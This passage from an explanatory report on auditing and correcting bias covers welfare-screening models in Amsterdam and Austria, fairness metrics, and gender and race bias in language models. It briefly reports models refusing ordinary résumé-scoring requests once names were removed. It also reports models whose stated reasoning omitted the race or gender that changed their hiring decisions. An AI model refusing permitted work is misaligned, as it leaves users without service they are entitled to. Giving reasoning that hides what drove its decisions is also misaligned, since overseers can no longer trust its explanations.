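None of these tests identifies which design decision caused a gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training turned the preference for men into one for women. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same explanation for a slight preference for women and non-white candidates. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and its successors also differ in size, corpus and tokenizer, and any of these might have contributed.

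The most direct check on post-training is to test the same model before and after it. Some developers of open models publish both versions, and a few also publish the stages in between. An invented example:

| Version of the model | Probability of "yes", men | Probability of "yes", women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 52% | 50% | 2 points for men |
| After training on example answers | 60% | 60% | none |
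| After training with the reward model | 70% | 73% | 3 points for women |

Post-training moved the gap by 5 points, 2 from the example answers and 3 from the reward model. The developer now knows which ratings to examine and whether the last step over-corrected.

A model without post-training may not follow instructions, so the auditor can write the application as an ordinary document that ends with "Invite to interview:" and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. Every version of the model has to get this same text. If only the finished model gets an instruction, the effect that Gao and Kreiss measured will distort the comparison.

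This method can't explain a gap that already exists before post-training. To investigate such a gap, a developer can train two models that differ in only one choice. Foroutan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did this in their experiments on English text and tokenizers, though they measured general performance rather than unequal treatment. The same design could show how the block list studied by Deas and colleagues affects a model. The developer would train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the same number of tokens from the unfiltered corpus, then give both the dialect test.

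The comparison needs several models trained each way, because training starts from random numbers and two runs on the same text can produce different gaps. Suppose three models trained with the block list have dialect gaps of 4.1, 4.5 and 4.9 points, and three trained without it have gaps of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.4. The averages, 4.5 and 3.1, differ by 1.4 points, which is more than the spread within either group, so the list probably caused the difference. If the gaps within each group had ranged over 3 points, the same difference could easily have been due to chance.

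Researchers use small models to keep costs down, but a filter may affect a large model differently. Post-training choices are cheaper to test because both models in the comparison can start from the same trained model.

Outsiders who can't train or inspect a company's model can still test the parts around it. Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Amazon's chatbot Rufus from another company's model and a system prompt that someone had published as Amazon's. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether to respond with a clarifying question or "I don't know." They suggest changing one component of such a copy at a time. If the dialect gap disappears when an auditor replaces the system prompt, the prompt is the likely cause. If the gap remains, the cause may be the model itself, but the auditor would need earlier versions from the developer to tell whether it came from the training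 corpus or post-training.

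## Correcting a biased scoring model

Rotterdam changed its model's variables four times, failed to remove the bias and suspended the model. A developer has other options, which are best tried in this order:

1. Change the target if it measures the wrong thing. In the American hospital study, predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the highest scores.
2. Repair variables that contain errors, add missing ones, and drop proxies that add little accuracy. MELD 3.0 added gender because a blood test understated how ill women were.
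3. Re-estimate the weights on recent, representative data, especially if someone set them by hand.
4. Reweight the training examples if the labels treat one group unfairly.
5. Constrain the fit, so that the fitting procedure looks for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays within a limit.
6. Set a separate threshold for each group.
7. Abandon the system.

A better target, better variables or better weights can improve the predictions for everyone. Reweighting the training examples, adding constraints or setting separate thresholds for each group leaves the target and variables unchanged, and usually narrows the gap between groups at some loss of accuracy. Reweighting and constraints require data on each person's group only for the training examples, but separate thresholds require it for every new applicant. Abandoning the system is the last option because its replacement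 may be biased too, but it should be the first if the developer can't justify the system's purpose.

### Why deleting gender often fails

Deleting the gender variable leaves its proxies in the model. In the earlier example of an employer whose supervisors underrated women, removing gender shifted part of the penalty to the weight for career breaks.

Removing proxies one at a time can fail too. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an American study based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, reports that most of the lenders in the study rely on this method, which they call "drop-one" analysis. They remove a variable, refit the model and see whether the gap narrows. Suppose that career breaks and part-time work coincide for every applicant in the records and that the model subtracts 2 points for each. If the developer removes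 part-time work, the refitted model will subtract 4 points for a career break, and every score will stay the same. The same happens if the developer removes career breaks instead, so neither variable seems to cause the gap.

Developers can sometimes do better by keeping gender while fitting the model and then scoring everyone as if they had the same gender. With both variables in the model, the employer's fitted weights would be −3 for "female" and 0 for a career break. If the employer then scores everyone as a man, nobody loses points for a supervisor's prejudice or for a break that made no difference. This works only if the gender weight reflects prejudice. In MELD 3.0 the gender weight corrects a real error, so scoring every patient as a man would bring that error back.

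Many American lenders couldn't use this method because they don't let the people who build a model see applicants' race or gender, fearing that using such data would itself count as discrimination. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the builders would learn that they had to change a model but wouldn't see the analysis showing what was wrong with it.

### Reweighting the training examples

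Reweighting gives each training example a sample weight that makes the outcome equally common in every group:

sample weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of examples that would have both this group and this outcome if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually have both. Suppose a city investigated 50 men and 50 women and labelled 20 of the men and 30 of the women positive, meaning they broke the rules.

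| | People | Sample weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, positive | 20 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 | 25 |
| Men, negative | 30 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83 | 25 |
| Women, positive | 30 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83 | 25 |
| Women, negative | 20 | 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 | 25 |

If gender is a model's only variable, these weights change its predictions from 40% for men and 60% for women to 50% for both. A model with more variables may still score women higher on average if women more often have other traits that predict a positive label.

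The formula assumes that the model shouldn't learn the difference between the groups' labels. That is sensible if investigators recorded women's honest mistakes as violations more often than men's. But if women did break the rules more often, the reweighted model will underestimate their risk. The formula gives the same weights in both cases because it uses only the number of labels of each kind. Even when some labels are wrong, it reduces the influence of all 30 women with a positive label, including those whose label is correct.

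### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam used reweighting on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Until then, caseworkers looked for irregularities in applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted the model to take over this first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with errors.

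The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results, so people can see how much each variable contributed to a score. The model used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. None of them recorded gender, nationality or origin, and the city also left out likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

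The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of residents and interest groups that included welfare recipients. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to variables such as year of birth, and the developers removed those that could lead to discrimination. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify the intrusion.

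#### The first results

The city chose to measure fairness by what Lighthouse Reports calls the *false positive share*, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

The original model gave these results:

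| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, erred more often on women and Dutch nationals.

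These patterns may be connected. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of the Dutch cases in the records would have ended without a finding. A model trained on those records would rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier, even if the two groups made errors equally often. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

#### Reweighting and the pilot

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among the applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among the applications that hadn't. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the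 Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that after the reweighting, the model became more biased against full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The nationality bias had also reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The city's own evaluation, however, found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false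 positives, though the bias analysis was inconclusive, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the gender result. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, or 22% more women than men. If the model had no gender bias, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The pilot is better evidence that the correction for nationality didn't hold than that the model had acquired a bias against women.

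The excess of investigations is easier to explain than the reversal. As in Rotterdam, unrepresentative training data made the scores too high. More than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people but wouldn't necessarily have removed the new gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

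In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs ended the project. The city estimates it had spent about 500,000 euros on it, plus 35,000 euros for the consultancy Deloitte. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model.

### Why fairness measures conflict

By the false positive rate, Amsterdam's first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. By the false discovery rate, it was biased against Dutch ones, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. Both statements are correct, and a simple identity connects them:

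false positive share = selection rate × false discovery rate

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needs no investigation

The city's figures imply that, by its own labels, 17.68 / 43.88 = 40% of non-Dutch applications and 13.70 / 25.86 = 53% of Dutch ones did not deserve investigation. That leaves 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones that did. These rates are so high that they probably describe a selected set of cases rather than all applicants.

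Suppose the city lowers the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 25.86% and changes nothing for Dutch applicants. False positives then make up 25.86% × 40% = 10.4% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7% of Dutch ones. If the city also equalizes the selection rates at 34.58%, the false discovery rate is 10.4 / 34.58 = 30% for non-Dutch applicants and 39.6% for Dutch ones. The city would have to select only 26% of non-Dutch applicants to equalize the false discovery rates instead, although their applications deserved investigation more often.

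Meeting the city's own goal would also have left a gap. With a false positive share of 13.7% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant who had done everything right would still be more likely to face an investigation. The false positive share can hide this because it also counts people whose applications deserved investigation, who can't be false positives. The false positive rate seems the better measure for a system whose harm falls mostly on innocent people, provided the labels show who is innocent.

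A developer can often narrow several gaps between groups at once, although the mathematics rules out full equality on all the measures. Lighthouse Reports is therefore too pessimistic when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. In the first model, both the selection rate and the false positive rate were higher for non-Dutch applicants, so flagging fewer innocent non-Dutch people would have narrowed both gaps. A model that made no errors would have false positive and false discovery rates of zero in both groups, and only the selection rates would differ. Improving the target and the variables first therefore makes the conflict between measures less severe.

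The conflict also depends on whether the true rates differ. If the difference between 47% and 60% arose from caseworkers' choices about whom to investigate, the conflict the city was trying to manage came from its own records.

### Correction methods on the Austrian data

Achterhold and colleagues, who reconstructed AMAS's model for young adults, also used their data on Viennese job seekers to fit a new logistic regression and compare four ways of correcting it. The first was to reweight the sample. About 40% of the women and 30% of the men had met the 90-day target, so successful women got a sample weight of 0.85 and successful men 1.15. The second method converted the variables into a new set meant to preserve information about job prospects while hiding gender. The third constrained the fit to limit the statistical link between gender and the score. The fourth set separate thresholds for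 women and men, and the researchers also tried it on the original AMAS weights.

The gaps in this table show how many percentage points higher women's rates were than men's. A false positive is again someone wrongly placed in the high-chance group.

| Model | Accuracy | False discovery rate | Gap in selection rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS weights | 67% | 50% | 19 | 19 |
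| AMAS weights, separate thresholds | 64% | 62% | 2 | 4 |
| New logistic regression | 69% | 45% | 30 | 23 |
| Reweighted | 66% | 52% | 10 | 9 |
| Converted variables | 64% | 57% | 9 | 6 |
| Constrained fit | 66% | 51% | 12 | 0 |
| Separate thresholds | 65% | 55% | 3 | 3 |

Re-estimating the weights improved accuracy slightly but widened the gender gap. All the correction methods narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Achterhold and colleagues call this loss tolerable, but the uncorrected models were not very accurate to begin with, and the corrected ones did no better than predicting failure for everyone.

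Part of the improvement came from treating men worse. If women made up about 40% of those who missed the target, separate thresholds on the AMAS weights lowered women's false positive rate from about 19% to 13% and raised men's from almost zero to about 9%. The overall rate rose from 7% to 11%, so more people who needed support would have lost it. A developer who reports only the gap between groups would miss the overall increase.

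#### Why the Austrian results look better

The Austrian and Amsterdam studies tested different things, although the first seems to show that correction works and the second that it doesn't. Achterhold and colleagues fitted and tested their corrections on a single sample, so the people in the test had registered as unemployed in the same months as those in the training data. Amsterdam's reweighted model also did well before the city used it on new applicants, but the Austrian models were never tested on new cases.

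The Austrian correction seems more likely to last than Amsterdam's. Its labels came from records of days worked, while Amsterdam's came from investigators' judgments, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. The Austrian sample also included people no caseworker had flagged as suspicious. But the researchers examined only gender, so they might not have noticed if a correction that helped women harmed migrants or parents. The test also included only about 200 people, so small differences between the methods mean little.

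### Separate thresholds compared with other methods

A much larger comparison suggests that some of these methods may be unnecessary. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether any method beats setting a separate threshold for each group. They trained 11,000 models, using ordinary training as well as methods that transform the data or constrain the fit. On each dataset, they took the model with the most accurate scores and gave each racial group its own threshold. At every level of inequality in error rates, this was at least as accurate as the other methods.

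Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons of fairness methods were misleading because the methods started from models of different quality. A method could look fairer at a given accuracy only because its underlying scores were better. They removed this advantage by stripping the fairness correction from every model before choosing the most accurate one.

A developer who only wants equal error rates, and may use group membership in each decision, could therefore build the most accurate model possible and go straight to separate thresholds. But Cruz and Hardt used datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million people and didn't test the reweighting formula used in Austria. With separate thresholds, two people with the same score can also get different decisions because of their gender or origin, which many people would object to and the law may forbid. Reweighting and constrained fits avoid this explicit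 difference in treatment, so they are worth trying first.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under US discrimination law, a company may be liable if a less discriminatory policy would have served its business needs equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that companies in fields covered by civil rights law should have a duty to make a reasonable search for one.

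In the simplest search, a developer retrains the same kind of model many times with different random choices, such as which records it learns from. The developer discards the models that aren't accurate enough and keeps the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* reports that models trained this way often differed by about 20 percentage points in this gap, but usually by less than 5 points in accuracy. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average.

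The gains shrink because each new model is less likely to beat the best one so far. If the models come in random order, the chance that the next one beats all n so far is 1 / (n + 1). After 60 models, that is 1/61, or 1.6%. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, the next model can't remove more than 5, so the expected gain is at most 5 × 1/61, or about 0.08 points. The company can stop when a gain of this size is worth less than the cost of training another model. *Statistical Guarantees* applies the same reasoning with a more cautious estimate of the chance of improvement, so that a company can decide when to stop as it trains the models.

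These experiments used samples of 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, which would probably make the retrained models more alike and leave less to gain. Retraining also does not fix a bad target variable.

As in a multiverse analysis, the model with the smallest gap may rank first partly by luck. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* describes a test in which researchers repeatedly drew 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and measured it again on another. On a large dataset of American incomes, the chosen models' gaps were 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than average. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the chosen models showed no significant improvement. The chosen model was the best of the 100 on the new records only about 1% of the time, no more often than a random pick would be.

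In lending, checking a less discriminatory alternative on new records is especially hard because a company learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test that regulators with limited data could use to check whether such an alternative exists.

Companies may reject a fairer model even after finding one. A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described companies that searched through thousands of models and chose the fairest of those performing within 1–2% of the best. Others worked with modellers who refused almost any loss of performance. One interviewee had often heard that a change of 0.000001 in a common accuracy measure was meaningful. Another objected that companies may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, so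 they could accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. Business managers usually make the final decision. Many interviewees said that lenders do this work mainly because regulators inspect them, and the American consumer finance regulator has since removed liability for unintended disparities from its main lending rule.

### Abandoning the model

An organisation should stop using a model if no version of it is both useful and acceptably fair. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further, concluding from more than ten years of research that risk profiling by European public bodies has systematically led to human rights violations, particularly in policing, social security and migration. This is a strong reason to demand evidence before a government profiles anyone, but it doesn't show that people decide more fairly without a model.

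Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that stopping it was "a bit like no decision" because the old process was biased too. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but, according to the Pulitzer Center, postponed it several times.

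Random checks would give everyone the same chance of being investigated, which equalizes the selection rates and the false positive rates. According to the labels in Amsterdam's first test, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants checked at random would have done nothing wrong, compared with 40% and 33% of those the model flagged. Random checks would therefore investigate more innocent people for each error they found. But they would also provide labels that don't depend on whom caseworkers suspect, and the city would need such labels to find out whether a model or its staff were less biased.

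## Correcting a biased language model

A developer can repair a scoring model by changing a variable or a weight. A language model has no list of chosen variables and weights, so its developers have to change the training text, the post-training, the prompt or the numbers the network computes as it runs. Only the company that trains a model can change its original training text. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further or edit it, while a customer who uses a model through an interface controls only the input and what happens to the output.

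### Adding and rebalancing languages

If a model works poorly in a language because it was trained on too little text in that language, the direct remedy is more text. Developers can change the sampling rule to raise the language's share of the training data, collect new documents, or continue training a finished model on that language. Experiments by Foroutan and colleagues favour adding text over cutting English, because extra English did little harm to performance in other languages as long as the amount of text in those languages stayed the same.

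Continued training greatly improved Llama 3.1's knowledge of Japan, and it is far cheaper than training a new model. But the smallest languages, such as Latgalian, have too little text for it, even if developers repeat the text. And when the total amount of training is fixed, improving a model in one language can make it worse in another.

These results measure how well a model predicts text or answers questions. A model can answer questions about a country accurately and still treat women and men there unequally. New text also brings its own stereotypes. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of how models infer users' identities, cites a 2022 finding that gender bias persists in multilingual language models. Rebalancing the training text therefore addresses missing knowledge, but gender bias needs a separate remedy.

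### Swapping gendered words

One such remedy trains the model on matching sentences about women and men. A program copies each sentence that mentions a person's gender, swaps the gendered words and adds the copy to the training text. Suppose a corpus continues "the doctor said" with "he" 80 times and with "she" 20 times. The copies add 20 uses of "he" and 80 of "she", so each now occurs 100 times, and the average penalty is smallest when the model assigns them equal probability.

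English needs few changes, but a simple word list still makes mistakes:

- Original: The doctor said he gave her his notes.
- Swapped: The doctor said she gave him her notes.

A program that swaps gendered words should turn "he gave her his notes" into "she gave him her notes". Here "her" becomes "him", but in "her notes" it must become "his". A list with one entry for "her" could produce "she gave his her notes", so the program has to work out each word's grammatical role. It also needs exceptions for sentences such as "she gave birth to twins".

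In a language with grammatical gender, the change spreads through the sentence. This Spanish example means "The new nurse is tired of the cold food":

- Original: La enfermera nueva está cansada de la comida fría.
- Only the noun swapped: La enfermero nueva está cansada de la comida fría.
- Correctly swapped: El enfermero nuevo está cansado de la comida fría.

In the second version, the article and two adjectives no longer agree with the noun. Making every feminine word masculine would also be wrong, because "comida" (food) is always feminine. The program has to change only the words that agree with the noun for the nurse. Some nouns, such as "la víctima" (the victim), have no masculine counterpart and stay feminine even when they refer to a man. A program that makes these mistakes would teach the model bad grammar, and the tools for analysing sentences are often weakest in the languages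 with the least text.

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists training on swapped text among the methods researchers developed for small older models such as BERT and GPT-2. Its comparison of remedies for chat models omits this method, so the results don't show how well swapping works on those models.

Swapping also can't correct how a model weighs certain words. If résumés call women "empathetic" more often than men, swapping makes the word equally common for both, but a model that predicts lower pay for people described as empathetic will still do so. Keita and colleagues found that such descriptions affected salary estimates separately from names and pronouns.

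### Changing the ratings and the examples

In post-training, developers can recruit more varied raters, but they still have to combine the ratings. In the earlier example about a dinner invitation, 75% of people in one country and 25% in another preferred a plain no. With equal numbers of raters from each country, half of all raters prefer it, so the fitted difference between the two answers' scores is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The reward model therefore treats the answers as equally good, although most people in each country have a clear preference. The language model will probably keep whatever habit it learned from its corpus. Fitting one reward model per country preserves the disagreement, but someone then has to decide which one to use for each user.

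If a model rates the answers by written principles instead, developers can publish the principles and outsiders can object to them, which is hardly possible with thousands of private ratings. The wording of the principles still matters. "Choose the answer that is less demeaning to women" does not penalise answers that demean men. "Choose the answer that would stay the same if the genders were reversed" covers both, but is wrong for medical questions where sex affects the diagnosis. The rating model may also apply either principle in a biased way.

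Developers can also train directly on examples that avoid stereotypes, and the mix of examples determines the probabilities the model learns. If half of the examples about a physicist continue with "she" and half with "he", the penalty is smallest when the model gives each word a probability of 50%. If all of them continue with "she", the penalty keeps falling as the probability of "she" approaches 100%.

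Xu and colleagues used examples of the second kind. One trained the model to continue a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work with "She is a young woman with perfect vision." They then tested the model on questions whose context doesn't contain the answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is the productive one in a shared office. The score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype, either by naming the other person or by declining to choose.

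| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 |
| Training on anti-stereotyped answers | 52.1 | 81.2 | 44.4 |
| Training to prefer them to stereotyped answers | 58.6 | 85.9 | 43.4 |
| General training for helpfulness and safety | 46.1 | 47.3 | 38.8 |
| Prompt that warns of bias | 52.6 | 91.6 | 46.7 |
| Prompt to avoid bias by thinking step by step | 82.8 | 92.6 | 87.2 |

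The questions named only the two people as options, so a model choosing at random would score 50. Most of the training barely changed the scores. General safety training made Mistral much worse, perhaps because the model less often declined to choose.

A more unusual method did better. Xu and colleagues trained a copy of each model to give biased answers, then moved the original's parameters the opposite way:

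new parameter = original − (biased copy − original)

A parameter that rose from 0.50 to 0.53 in the biased copy would become 0.47. Subtracting the changes in this way raised Llama's score to 82.8 and Qwen's to 64.6.

None of these scores can detect overcorrection, because a model that always called the wheelchair user more productive would score 100.

### Over-correction

Correcting a bias too far creates a new one in the opposite direction. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, looked for this in OpenAI's models. They wrote 20 pairs of phrases in the style of a schoolchild, each pair containing a feminine stereotype and a masculine one, and asked the models to imagine the writer of each phrase. The models almost always attributed the feminine phrases to girls, but they also attributed many of the masculine phrases to girls. GPT-3.5 even described a girl in 9 of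 10 answers about a child who had drawn a self-portrait as a boy. When questioned, it cited diversity in five of those nine cases.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate whether it was acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its average rating was 1.0 for harassing a woman and 3.3 for harassing a man, and 1.0 and 4.2 for abuse. The averages for torture were 4.3 and 4.7, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked to rank the same acts by how wrong they were, GPT-4 made no distinction by gender.

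The published margins of error assume that the 200 answers about each kind of phrase are independent, but those answers come from only 20 phrases. Treating each phrase as a single observation lowers the test statistic for GPT-4o from 6.9 to about 2.8, which is still significant.

#### Whether it persists

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated the phrase test and the questions about abuse and torture on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. The table combines some of their results with the 2024 results. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that went against the stereotype, counting an answer that gave a non-binary writer as half.

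| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases | Abusing a woman (1–7) | Abusing a man (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.0% | 53.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 4.3% | 31.2% | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 25.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.8% | 39.1% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
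| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 31.5% | 3.8% | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The phrase bias is no longer a general pattern. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 still leaned significantly towards girls, and Sonnet's result is not significant when the phrases that state the child's gender are removed. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek leaned towards boys, and GPT-5.5 showed no difference.

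The bias about violence has persisted. Six of the ten models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. The gap grew from 3.2 points in GPT-4 to 5.1 in GPT-5.5, which also had a gap of 4.2 points for torture. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 sometimes refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman.

Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, found bias in the same direction in all six of the decision models he tested. These are language models that return a probability for each of several fixed answers, so that software can act on the most likely one. But one of the strongest results from 2024 did not replicate. In a story about a bomb disposal expert, GPT-4 had rated a woman's violence against a man 4.65 points more acceptable than a man's against a woman. In the decision models, the difference was at most 0.88.

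A question about abuse and the apocalypse is a poor basis for judging how a model treats people. Havinga also tested yes-or-no decisions about loans, visas and transplants, changing only the person's gender. Five of the six models showed a statistically significant preference for women, but the average probability of a favourable answer rose by at most 1.5 percentage points. In hiring tests, Gao and colleagues found a similar reversal for race. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured applicants with typically white names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o mini favoured those with typically Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no statistically significant gap. Over-correction is therefore common in current models but not inevitable, and its effect on ordinary decisions is usually small.

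#### Whether post-training causes it

Fulgu and Capraro attribute the bias to post-training. They argue that models without it tend to be less inclusive, that GPT-3.5 cited diversity when explaining its answers, and that the bias appeared for abuse, a central topic in debates about gender equality, but not for torture. These arguments are inconclusive because they didn't test a model before post-training, a model's explanation of its own answer is unreliable, and GPT-5.5's large gap for torture doesn't fit the last argument. The bias may also come from people. Bolzoni and Capraro cite a 2016 study in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, and the training text may well contain the same attitude.

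Better evidence comes from comparing models before and after post-training. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) tested how models respond to descriptions of conflicts that differ only in the gender of the person at fault. Post-training often made the responses more punitive towards men while keeping the language of therapy for women. The paper uses the word "amplify", which suggests that the difference often existed before post-training. Larger models showed stronger bias against men, so greater capability doesn't solve the problem.

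*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) shows how a correction can overshoot. Its training method makes stereotyped statements less probable and penalizes any gap between the probabilities the model assigns to the two genders. Without that penalty, two of the smaller models often replaced stereotypes with their opposites. Developers who train a model against a stereotype therefore need to limit how far the correction goes.

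### Instructions not to discriminate

An instruction in the prompt takes almost no effort to add and works with any model. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, asking a model to think step by step about avoiding bias did better than nearly all the training methods. But the comparison used short, artificial questions.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in a realistic hiring task. They tried four instructions, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and changed the names on real résumés. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap in favour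 of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The gender gaps, always in women's favour, were generally smaller.

The effect was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference, so they don't seem to explain the direction of the bias. Reading the models' reasoning didn't explain the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

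*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports a similar failure in Japanese. Five models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and women's names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. Telling the models to completely disregard the applicant's name and gender lowered this increase to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

#### Removing names

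If a model doesn't ignore a name, a developer can delete the name. The Japanese study did this with an automatic filter, and the gap almost vanished. This was inevitable because the women's and men's résumés differed only in the name and became identical without it. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests once a placeholder replaced the name.

Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides names. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for Singapore. The versions had no names, but included hobbies, languages and volunteer work typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The 18 models tested could often identify the group, and favoured clues associated with Chinese and white men. The American and Japanese tests found a bias towards women, so developers can't assume that a model's remaining bias will favour women. Deleting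 these clues as well as names would remove relevant skills, such as a second language.

#### Acting only on confident answers

Makers of decision models recommend that software act only on confident answers. Havinga tested this on questions about gender that the context didn't answer. The rule removed many of the answers, but it kept more of the stereotyped ones than of the others. With IBM's granite-switch, the stereotyped share of answers that named a person rose from 76% to 85%.

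Letting models decline to guess worked better. When Havinga asked who had written phrases that gave no clue to gender and required a choice of gender, Cloudflare's clef-flash answered "girl" 85% of the time. When "can't tell" was an option, clef-flash chose it every time, as did three of the other five models. A developer whose software has to sort people into two groups can send the undecided cases to a person.

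### Removing a gender direction

Instead of telling a model to ignore gender, developers can try to remove gender from its internal numbers. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, developed the method for word vectors. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector of each pair from the other, and found the direction that these differences had most in common. If g is this direction, with length 1, and w is the vector of a word that should be neutral, the corrected vector is

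w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The product w · g measures how far the word points in the gender direction. The formula subtracts that part and stretches the remainder back to length 1.

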